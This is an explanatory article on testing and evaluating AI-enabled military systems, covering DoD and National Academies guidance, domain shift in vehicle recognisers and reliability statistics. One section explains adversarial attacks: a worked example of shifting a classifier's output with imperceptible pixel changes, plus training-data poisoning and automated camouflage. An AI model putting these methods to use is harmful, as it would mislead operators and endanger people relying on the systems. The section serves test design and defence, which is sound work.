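# How much testing AI-enabled military systems need

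## What is military testing for, and when does it count as enough?

Military test and evaluation means collecting data on how a weapon, vehicle, sensor or other system performs and using the data to judge whether it is fit for its purpose. Armed forces test to inform decisions, such as whether to buy a design in quantity or give it to a unit that may have to fight with it. An AI-enabled system has at least one component, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions. The term covers both a tool that marks vehicles in satellite pictures and an aircraft that steers itself.

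In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force and Space Force asked what level of testing is "necessary and sufficient throughout an AI-enabled system's entire life cycle". The committee answered that no single level exists. The right amount depends on the context, and the committee listed what makes up that context:

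- the degree of urgency
- end-user requirements or operational imperatives, meaning what the people who operate the system need from it
- technology and human readiness levels, two nine-step scales that rate how mature a technology is and how ready a system is for the people who will use it
- risks, including threats, unintended consequences and opportunity costs
- scope, or the range of tasks and conditions the system has to handle
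- scale, or how widely a force will use it
- the required levels of predictability, reliability, explainability and transparency

The list does not weight its entries, and some of them, most clearly risk, can justify either more testing or less. The risk that a system might misfire is a reason to test more, but the committee also counted opportunity costs as a risk, and an extra year of trials delays the system by a year. To address this tension, the committee advised the Air Force to let the precautionary principle (caution, pause and review where effects are unknown or disputed) guide it without unduly constraining it.

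The committee also held that end-users, as much as developers and test organisations, decide how much testing is enough, and that users will always compare the new system with what they had before the AI. A tool that finds 80 per cent of the vehicles in an image is better than analysts who find 60 per cent by eye in the time they have, but worse than those who find 95 per cent. Since 2017, American law has allowed, but not required, the armed services to send Congress a report comparing the performance of a newly tested item with that of the older one, if the comparison needs no further testing.

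### Necessary and sufficient

The committee did not define "necessary" or "sufficient", but both can be usefully defined in terms of the decision that testing informs, which is whether to field the system. Evidence is necessary if the decision to field the system would be unjustified without it. Testing is sufficient when more evidence would not change the decision.

Suppose an army will accept a vehicle-spotting tool only if it finds at least 80 of 100 vehicles hidden on a desert range. If the tool has found 84 of the first 90, the last ten cannot change the result, so the army has tested enough for that requirement. The army could also stop and reject the tool if it missed 21 of the first 50, because it could no longer reach 80. But if a unit will use the tool in northern Norway in winter, more desert trials cannot justify fielding it there, and the army does not have enough evidence until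 it has tested the tool in snow. In practice, testers can rarely prove that no further result would change the decision, and can only judge that a change is unlikely.

Both definitions depend on which decision is at stake, and so does American practice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), its general rule book for operational testing, requires each programme to keep a "decision support key" that matches every major decision with the kind and amount of data it needs. It also requires a "risk-based level of testing" assessment to determine how much independent testing a programme needs, given the decision ahead and the data already in hand. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold, but both tie "enough" to a particular decision. For instance, a limited operational assessment can support sending an early version of a system to one theatre, for that use alone,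 but it cannot replace the full initial operational test for a major weapon programme. The instruction appears to remain in force, since the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still orders testing under it.

American law distinguishes between whether a system was tested enough and whether it performed well. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to report, after the operational tests of a major programme, whether the testing was adequate and, separately, whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. A system can fail an adequate test or, more dangerously, look excellent in an inadequate one.

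### The traditional sequence for an aircraft

US forces divide testing into two kinds. Developmental testing checks during design and development that a system meets its technical specifications. For an aircraft, this covers components, subsystems, the integration of hardware and software, production quality and, most basically, whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Operational testing checks that typical users can do their mission with the system under realistic conditions. A radar may reach every detection range in its contract and still fail operational testing because tired crews misread its display.

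The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the operational test required before a major weapon goes into full production. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in combat. An earlier National Academies study traces this separation from the developer to 1971, when Congress began to require reports on operational test results. The Pentagon then told the services to name field commands, independent of both the developers and the eventual users, to plan and run the tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983.

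In the Air Force's traditional testing sequence, as the National Academies describe it, the office that manages the programme first writes a test and evaluation master plan. The plan contains the thresholds (the lowest acceptable performance), the objectives (the performance the service hopes for), the criteria for judging results and the points at which officials will make decisions. Developmental testing follows. An aircraft that fails goes back to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing, where engineers re-examine its technical performance. If it passes, the service may field it.

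Production overlaps with this sequence. The manufacturer first builds at a low rate, partly to supply units built to the production standard for the operational tests. A major weapon programme is not allowed to exceed that rate until initial operational testing is complete.

The service then declares initial operating capability when an ordinary unit, rather than a test unit, can use the aircraft effectively. Full operating capability, which may come several years later, requires that the aircraft has proved able to perform all its intended missions in various environments and that the unit can both use and maintain it. This second milestone marks the completion of testing and development, so planners can define in advance what counts as enough testing for an aircraft.

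The Department of Defense sets out four qualities that the operational test must establish by then. Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions against opposition, so testers judge the people and the equipment together. Suitability is the degree to which a force can keep the system in satisfactory use in the field, and it covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and supply. Survivability is whether the system and its users can come through an attack, such as a missile, a cyber intrusion or electronic jamming, and resume the mission. Lethality, which applies only to weapons, is the degree to which the weapon can destroy or disable what the target needs for its own mission. Testers of lethality also look at collateral damage. The statutory definition of operational testing names only effectiveness and suitability, but the 2024 instruction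 directs testers to give survivability and lethality equal consideration where they apply.

### AI models and the systems that contain them

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, from early planning to use in the field. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

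The manual defines an AI model as the component that does the AI work, turning input data into outputs by computation, statistics or machine learning. A learned model takes its logic from patterns in its training data, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes the decision rules. To build a model that recognises tanks, developers collect thousands of images, label the ones that contain tanks, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They tune the process on a second set of images and measure the finished model's performance on a third. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data may produce different models.

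That measurement produces a figure such as accuracy, the share of images that the model classified correctly. Testers cannot infer any of the four qualities directly from this figure. If the system containing an accurate model is too slow, or its operators ignore the model, the unit would be no more effective than before. The manual therefore directs operational testers to concentrate on the model as part of the whole system.

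Training continues after a model enters service. The National Academies committee said that fielded models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A tank-recogniser trained on summer imagery will eventually encounter snow, or a vehicle that nobody had photographed before. Developers therefore repeatedly monitor the model in use, record the inputs on which it performed worse, label them, retrain the model with them, test the new version on both the old and new conditions, and redeploy it. The committee gives the example of driverless car developers, some of whom have their test cars record data selectively, when the AI and the human driver disagree, and use the recordings to refine the model. Military aircraft would need equipment to do the same, and a way to get the data back from places with poor communications.

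Each turn of the cycle produces a different model and so, in principle, requires a new decision about whether to field it. This is one reason a sequence with a fixed end suits AI poorly. The cycle also depends on someone monitoring the model in service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and those on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, without a plan for monitoring, officials have no obvious way to learn that a model needs retraining.

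How much there is to test also depends on where the model sits. The National Academies committee divided AI implementations into three classes.

An element is a single AI function inside a larger system, such as the function that keeps an aircraft from flying into the ground. The pilot does little more than accept its output or switch it off. Testers can examine an element in isolation, much as they would any software unit, but the difficulty varies with the algorithm. The committee considered it straightforward to prove a route-planning algorithm correct, but a neural network that detects targets has a very different structure and different weaknesses.

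An independent system combines one or more AI elements with other components, including a user interface, to produce results for a well-specified problem. The committee's example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery. People work with such a system through fixed screens and procedures. Testers can build on ordinary systems testing, but interactions between different AI elements can complicate it.

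In a joint cognitive system, a human and a machine together solve a problem that neither could solve alone. An example is a pilot flying an aircraft with several AI elements. The pilot sets goals, hands tasks to the machine and takes them back as the situation changes, so testers have to test the human as part of the system. The committee rated this the hardest class because it is a system of systems that includes the human operator. It is also vulnerable to subtle mismatches between what people and computers can do, which are difficult to anticipate or simulate.

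A system can shift from one class towards another after testers have assessed it. The committee warned that adding a chatbot to an interface may complicate testing by leading people to expect the two-way interaction of a joint system when the machine cannot provide it. Maven has since acquired a language model. US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's generative model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes generative models, so testers must use more general rules, such as DoD Instruction 5000.98, for this use of Maven.

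## Why does the answer for hardware not carry over to AI?

Any test programme samples only a small part of the conditions a system will face in service. An army may fire a few hundred rounds from a new howitzer before buying it, and crews will then fire the gun for decades at ranges, elevations and temperatures that no tester tried. Testers can stop after so few rounds because they rely on four assumptions about hardware.

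Hardware testing depends above all on known physics, which connects one test result to the next. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for American government test teams, describes a physical system by its performance envelope, the limits of environment, task and performance within which it works. Inside the envelope, behaviour generally changes smoothly and slowly. Engineers also know the exceptions. For example, an aircraft or a shell behaves very differently near the speed of sound, and two-way voice links become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can therefore space their trials widely across most of the envelope and closely around the known exceptions. Design of experiments, a standard statistical method, depends on this smoothness. Testers measure performance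 at selected combinations of conditions, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate performance at untested combinations.

Testers also assume that they have a complete specification. For a howitzer, it might give the minimum and maximum range, the precision and the rate of fire, and anyone with the right instruments can check whether the gun meets it. Testers assume that the design is stable, so the guns delivered to troops match the one that passed the tests. Finally, they assume that failures come mostly from wear or manufacturing defects and occur independently. If a bearing seizes in one vehicle, testers can expect the rest of the fleet to keep running, and they can count such failures to calculate the average time between them.

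Hardware sometimes violates these assumptions, such as when a bad batch of steel cracks axles across a whole fleet. But the assumptions hold well enough for a modest number of tests to support a decision about thousands of untested situations.

### How learned models break the assumptions

Nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what makes a picture a picture of a tank, so developers of an image recogniser rely on whatever rule training finds in the labelled examples. That rule may have little to do with tanks. It may also have hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which generally have no plain meaning that a tester could check.

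Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

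That result shows only that the background contains a clue, which a network given the whole image might ignore. Better evidence comes from ATRNet-STAR, a set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types that China's National University of Defense Technology built in 2025, according to *SAR-GTR* (2025). Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent on the terrain it had trained on and 22.8 per cent on new terrain. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, accuracy on new terrain rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been lowering accuracy, but most of the loss remained. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images, reported similar accuracy for other networks after the same change of terrain, from 12.9 to 33.6 per cent.

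For many AI models, two successful tests reveal less about the conditions between them than they would for hardware. A classifier, for example, in effect divides possible images into regions, one for each label, and an image close to a border gets a different label when a few details change. The Department of Defense warns that many common models fail intermittently throughout their operating range, rather than only at its edges, and that in most cases no theory predicts where their behavior will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound. Design of experiments estimates its own error from the scatter at the tested points, so it tends to make such a model look more predictable than it is. Testers may even be unable to repeat a failure, because they cannot recreate the exact input that caused it.

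Testers cannot try every input. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of drones and ground robots that search for landmines, lists eleven things that can differ between training and use, including soil texture, vegetation, shadows, season and camera viewpoint. Even if each had only three possible values, there would be 177,147 combinations, each covering a vast number of different images. Aircraft also face many combinations of speed, height, load and weather, but engineers know from aerodynamics which variables matter and how they interact.

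**Domain shift** is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). On a 0-to-100 measure that combines naming the vehicle correctly with locating it precisely, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 for foliage, 60.4 for netting and 75.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, though the last was tested on only four vehicle types. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another.

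The team then used generative AI to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the camouflaged score to 69.9, recovering a little under half the loss, and did not harm performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Developers can therefore reduce a domain shift they foresee. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images and the team tried only one detector, so the exact figures may not apply to other detectors.

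The shift from civilian to military images is larger. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, took detectors trained on civilian images and tested them on footage that a European defence consortium had recorded in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without naming the type, but the best scored 29.3 out of 100. Some of the errors would matter little in combat, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box drawn around it, but the team still concluded that training on military images is crucial.

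Fielded systems suffer from domain shift too. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Project Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has changed since then, so these figures may not describe the current version.

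The answer for hardware assumes a stable design. Stein and colleagues trained each detector three times, and because training involves chance, the scores varied, usually with a standard deviation between 1 and 5 points. In Shaya's experiments on viewing angle, the standard deviation averaged 0.7 points. Chance in training therefore often has a modest effect on average scores, but a test result applies to the one trained model that was tested, not to the training procedure. Later retraining replaces that model, and some models continue to learn during operation.

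Hardware reliability testing usually treats failures as separate events. Software does not wear out, and every copy of a learned model makes the same error when given the input that triggers it. If 200 drones carry a recogniser that fails in snow, all 200 may fail on the same morning. An average time between failures calculated from summer trials would not reflect this risk.

### Adversaries who search for weak points

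Testers use trials to estimate how often a system fails in the conditions they sampled, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails. A simplified model shows how much more often the system can fail against an enemy than in trials.

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel of a 128-by-128 image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the image a tank if the sum passes a threshold. Random noise that makes each of the 16,384 pixels one shade lighter or darker mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.01 × √16,384, or 1.3. An attacker who knows the weights can lighten or darken each pixel so that every change moves the sum the same way, which shifts it by 0.01 × 16,384, or 164. The attacker's image looks the same to a person, but the sum shifts 128 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like such a sum when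 the changes are small. Randomly chosen trials would almost never include the attacker's pattern.

An enemy in the field can rarely edit the pixels directly but can attack in other ways. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists tampering with the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or even the test data. An enemy can also manipulate what reaches the sensor, which the board compares to camouflage. Researchers have begun to automate the design of such camouflage. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that edits photographs of vehicles so that the vehicles blend into their surroundings but keep their shape.

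Enemies also jam radars and decoy missiles, so testers are used to hostile action. But average performance is a particularly poor guide to a model whose failures are scattered among its successes. The Department of Defense therefore expects testers will usually have to assess average and worst-case performance separately. Design of experiments may suit the average. For the worst case, testers play the enemy and use the result of each trial to choose the next, looking for failures between the test points in the original plan.

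### Airspeed and viewing angle

Flight testers expand an aircraft's envelope point by point. One danger they look for is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that can tear an aircraft apart at high speed. The crew starts at a safe speed, sets the structure vibrating and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away.

Suppose the damping is 6 per cent at 300 knots, 5 per cent at 350 and 4 per cent at 400, and the engineers' aerodynamic model predicts 3 per cent at 450. If the crew measure about 3 per cent on the next flight, they can continue, but if they measure 2 per cent, they stop until engineers have found the cause. Real damping can fall abruptly, so crews increase speed in smaller steps as the margin shrinks. But each measurement that agrees with the prediction supports the aerodynamic model, and therefore its predictions for the untested speeds between the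 test points.

A tester might try the same with a recogniser, replacing airspeed with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down at the vehicle. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR at one angle and tested them at the others, using the same number of training images each time.

| Training angle | Accuracy at 15° | Accuracy at 30° | Accuracy at 45° | Accuracy at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
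| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

The figures for the training angles come from images that Shaya also used to select the best version of each network, so they may slightly overstate how well the networks perform.

Across all of Shaya's combinations of training angles, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. A tester could reasonably predict that a larger gap will reduce accuracy more. But the averages are a poor guide to any single case. The network trained at 45° scored 71.9 per cent when the radar looked from 15° shallower and 41.6 per cent when it looked from 15° steeper. A tester who had tried only the shallower angle and expected similar accuracy at the steeper one would have been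 wrong by about 30 percentage points.

Good results at two angles don't guarantee good results at the angles between them either. A network trained at 15° and 60° scored 72.6 per cent on images from those angles, but only 57.9 per cent at 30° and 56.9 per cent at 45°. More training images might narrow the difference, but Shaya did not test this. The set also has no images between its four angles, so it can't be used to measure accuracy at an angle such as 37°.

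Part of the reason is that engineers can calculate how a radar image will change with viewing angle, but no comparable theory predicts how a neural network's answer will change with the image. Even fairly small changes in angle can alter which parts of a target dominate the radar reflection, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

A test can also miss the problem entirely. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60° and of the other ten types at 15° only, rotating which ten lacked 60° images. When tested at 60°, the networks recognised 68.6 per cent of the images of the types trained at both angles but 9.0 per cent of the images of the other ten, about 90 per cent of which they labelled as one of the 30. A tester who tried only vehicles trained at both angles would have concluded that the network worked fairly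 well at 60°. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes that the system refer an image to an analyst whenever a candidate vehicle has no training images near that angle.

The US Air Force met a similar problem in a 2021 trial that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described publicly. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that an experimental target-recognition program performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent.

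The 90 per cent was therefore the program's own confidence score, not a measured accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the trial cannot show which of them reduced accuracy. Defense One did not report the number of images, and the 25 per cent was Simpson's approximate figure. The trial is better evidence that confidence scores can mislead than of how much a change of angle reduces accuracy. An operator who relied on those scores would have had no warning that the program was working outside the conditions it had trained for.

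Simpson blamed the training data, and such data are hard to improve. An air force cannot easily film more Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from more angles, as developers of driverless cars can with pedestrians.

### What is new compared with ordinary software

Much of this also applies to conventional software, which armed forces have tested for decades. Every copy of a program contains the same bugs. A single wrong comparison in the code can change the output abruptly, there are usually too many possible inputs to list, and hackers search for weak points. Modern aircraft and missiles depend on software, so the hardware assumptions already fit them poorly before machine learning. The National Academies committee held that the Air Force's established test processes, which had worked for most weapons over 70 years, fail for software as well as for AI.

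Some AI is also no harder to test than other software. The Department of Defense describes systems that follow rules written by people, such as expert systems, as "just software". The route planner that the committee considered straightforward to prove correct is an example. If each road on the map has a danger score, "correct" can mean that no other route has a lower total score than the one the planner chooses. A common method works outwards from the starting point. At each step, it takes the unsettled point with the lowest total so far and settles the route to it. If no road has a negative score, a detour through any other unsettled point would have at least as high a total, so no better route to that point exists. This argument covers every such map, including those that nobody has tested. It does not guarantee that the map is up to date or that the scores reflect the real danger on each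 road.

Even for learned recognisers, the Defense Science Board considered current test processes "generally adequate" when the targets are major combat vehicles. It reasoned that these vehicles and the sensors used to observe them change slowly, that training data exist for different environments, and that testers can measure success and false alarms. Conventional trials can be informative if all of this is true, but the board's conclusion depends on how well the data cover the operating conditions. A tank may stay in service for decades, but its crew can change its appearance in an hour with branches and netting. Liezenga and colleagues also describe public military datasets as scarce, though the board may have had larger American collections in mind.

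Most differences between AI and earlier systems are differences of degree. Learned models often take more varied inputs than other software, change more frequently and give an enemy additional ways to attack. Testers do not need to account for variation between training runs if the developer freezes one trained model and fields exact copies of it. Ordinary software also has failures that affect every copy at once.

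The lack of a specification makes AI different in kind from conventional systems. A programmer can compare ordinary code with its specification, find the faulty line and correct it. An AI model that recognises tanks has no complete definition of a tank to be checked against, and its errors usually can't be traced to a single line, so developers typically change the training data, retrain the model and test it again.

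The other difference in kind is that, for most learned models, testers have no theory that extends a test result to new conditions. They can use physics to draw conclusions about an aircraft at speeds it has not flown, and logic to prove that a route planner works on maps it has not received. Mathematical methods can set limits on the errors of some learned models, but for the rest, testers can apply a result only to conditions that resemble the test, and they have to judge for themselves which differences affect the model.

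## How many trials would it take to prove reliability by testing alone?

When new conditions do resemble the test, testers can calculate how many trials they need. A trial is any attempt that either succeeds or fails, such as trying to recognise a vehicle. Reliability is the probability that a trial succeeds.

Suppose a recogniser has a reliability of 0.95. Its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and its chance of succeeding n times in a row is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 trials that chance is 4.8 per cent, and it is smaller for a less reliable recogniser. So if a recogniser gets through 59 trials without a failure, either its reliability is above 0.95 or it had a run of luck that happens less than 5 per cent of the time. Testers then claim a reliability of at least 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence.

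In general, to show reliability R with confidence C, testers need Rⁿ to be no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers round the result up to a whole trial.

| Reliability to show | Trials without failure, 80% confidence | Trials without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 161 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,609 | 2,995 |

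At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so proving a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that an AI may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, especially for safety-critical functions. The table's bottom row is in the same range.

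Very small samples can support only weak claims. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations, is set to report no statistics on fewer than 15 samples. Even 15 successes in 15 trials would show only that reliability is at least 0.82, at 95 per cent confidence. The package's developers also prefer to compare two systems on the same test items, because differences in difficulty between items then cancel out. An army that only wants to know whether a new recogniser is better than the old one can therefore often use fewer trials than it would need to measure either one precisely.

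The 95 per cent confidence level means that a recogniser below the required reliability would pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a recogniser that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. The difference matters when developers retrain a model after each failed test and submit it again. If a developer submits ten versions, all with a reliability just under 0.95, and testers run 59 fresh trials on each, the chance that at least one version passes by luck is about 39 per cent.

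### Allowing for failures

The zero-failure rule often rejects good systems. A recogniser with a reliability of 0.99 has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so an army that required a reliability of 0.95 would reject this much better product almost half the time.

Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a failure, but they need more trials to keep the same confidence. With one failure allowed, the chance that a recogniser with reliability R passes is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

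Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹

If one failure is allowed, a recogniser with a reliability of 0.95 has a less than 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 93 trials. That is 34 more trials than a test that allows no failures, and allowing a second failure would raise the total to 124. Allowing one failure also raises the chance that a recogniser with a reliability of 0.99 passes, to 76 per cent.

Testers have to choose the pass rule before they start. Suppose they plan 59 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 93, reasoning that 93 trials with one failure is also a pass. A recogniser with a reliability of 0.95 now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent.

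Sequential testing lets testers look at the results as they arrive without losing control of the error rates. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for American military testing during the Second World War. Testers choose two reliabilities, such as 0.99 for a recogniser they would want to accept and 0.95 for one they would want to reject. They keep a running ratio, starting at 1, of the probability of the results if the reliability is 0.99 to their probability if it is 0.95. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each failure divides it by 5, because a failure is five times as likely from the worse recogniser. Testers accept the recogniser when the ratio reaches 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the chances of rejecting a 0.99 recogniser and of accepting a 0.95 one to about 5 per cent each.

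Under these rules, 72 successes in a row are enough to accept a recogniser, each failure adds 39 to the successes required, and two failures in the first eight trials are enough to reject it. The test takes roughly 110 trials on average if the true reliability is 0.99 and 80 if it is 0.95. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 181 trials and allows four failures. Using fewer trials matters most when each one is expensive, as with live drone flights, and less with stored images, because collecting and labelling them costs far more than running the model.

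### Failures over time

For a system that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, testers count failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 1 − C gives the time that testers need:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95 per cent confidence, the test time required without a failure, T, is about 3/λ, where λ is the highest acceptable failure rate. To show that a system runs for an average of at least 100 hours between failures, testers need about 300 hours without a failure, or 161 hours at 80 per cent confidence.

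Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* connected the two versions of the rule. If software processes K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability p, its failure rate is about K × p an hour. A recogniser that examines ten images a second and makes one error in a million images would make an error about every 28 hours.

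Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar limit with a different method. It considers what an observer can conclude from a period without failures, knowing nothing else about the program. Under its assumptions, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing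 therefore has to watch it do so for a billion hours first, or about 114,000 years.

The best-known figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, whose rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than show that it is below a limit, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or for about 400 years.

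*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND and two companies for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because the zero-failure rule does not use a bell curve. It has little effect on the figure of 8.8 billion miles, because Kalra and Paddock expected 96 deaths over that distance, enough for a bell curve to be reasonably accurate.

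All three studies concern very rare failures, but many military requirements are less strict. Littlewood and Strigini observed that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators of similar systems, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy is more likely to fail. An army can use trials alone to show that a recogniser finds 95 per cent of vehicles. But it would need about 30 million images of ambulances, with none mistaken for a missile launcher, to show that the recogniser makes that mistake less than once in 10 million such images.

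In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

### Ways around the numbers

Testers can shorten the testing by running trials faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if their flight-control system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.32 years. Image recognisers seem well suited to this, because testers can run thousands of stored images in minutes. But they also need the right answer for each image, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than running the software.

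Developers can also fix each fault that testing reveals and use the trend in failures to predict future reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found that this brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command-and-control system, total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. The prediction also usually assumes that each repair removes a fault without adding another. This assumption is weaker for a learned model, because retraining can change its answers to inputs it used to get right.

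A third approach is to combine components. If two recognisers each miss one vehicle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one vehicle in a million. Testers could then run 2,995 trials on each recogniser instead of about 3 million on the pair. But Butler and Finelli described an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Similarly, two recognisers may both miss a well-hidden vehicle.

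### Crediting earlier evidence

The RAND calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) objected in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that developers usually have other evidence before road tests begin, such as simulations and checks on simpler backup systems. With Bayesian methods, an assessor can use this evidence to state a prior, meaning their confidence before the trials, and then update it with the results.

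Few assessors can justify a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask assessors for only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system meets its design goal, and assume the least favourable prior that fits it.

Suppose developers design a recogniser for a reliability of 0.999, and the army wants 95 per cent confidence that its reliability is above 0.95. An assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any trials, that it meets the design goal. In the least favourable case, the recogniser either just meets that goal or is just below 0.95. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour and needs 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.95, or 1.05, so 15 successes are enough. The answer changes greatly with the starting confidence:

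| Confidence before the trials | Trials without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 103 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. RAND's figure was 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, while one who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

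The main objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior may determine the result, as it does entirely in the table's last row. Littlewood and Strigini gave a more extreme example, in which testers can run a program for only 1,000 hours but want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The testers would essentially have to believe this before testing began.

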